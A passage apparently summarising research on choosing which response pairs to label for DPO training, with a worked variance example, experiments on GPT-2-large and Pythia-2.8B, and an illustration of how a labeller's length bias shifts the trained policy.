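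Suppose that only two features matter, that each comparison reveals something about one of them, and that behaviour is four times as sensitive to the first. If a share $s$ of the labels goes to the first feature, the trace is

$$\frac{4}{s} + \frac{1}{1-s}$$

The trace is 10 when the labels are split evenly between the two features, and it reaches its minimum of 9 when two thirds of them go to the first. The even split therefore needs about 11% more labels for the same bound. If all the labels went to the first feature, the policy would learn nothing about the second, and the trace would be infinite.

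The ideal design depends on the best policy's parameters, which nobody knows before training, so the researchers use the reference model's parameters instead. In simulations this did almost as well as the ideal design. Favouring responses to which the reference model assigns high probability did badly, because likely responses are not necessarily informative.

They also tested the method on language models. For GPT-2-large, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, they selected 175 comparisons, either by choosing among 1,000 prompts or by choosing two of eight responses to each of 175 prompts. For Pythia-2.8B, they selected 50% or 60% of the pairs in HH-RLHF. In each case, the design beat an arbitrary selection of the same size. These results contrast with those of Oh and colleagues, but the two methods differ greatly, and good selection should matter most when there are only 175 labels.

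The theory allows for random labelling errors but not for systematic ones. If the labeller adds a bonus for length, DPO approaches the best policy for the biased reward instead of the true one.

For example, suppose the reference model writes a short and a long response equally often, with $\beta=0.5$. The short response is better by 0.5, but the labeller scores the long one 1.0 higher than the short one. With unlimited labels, the trained policy would write the long response 88% of the time and fall short of the best value of $J$ by 0.41, while the untrained reference model falls short by only 0.06. The choice of pairs can reduce the error that shrinks with $n$, but the loss from the labeller's bias stays the same however many pairs the developer labels.
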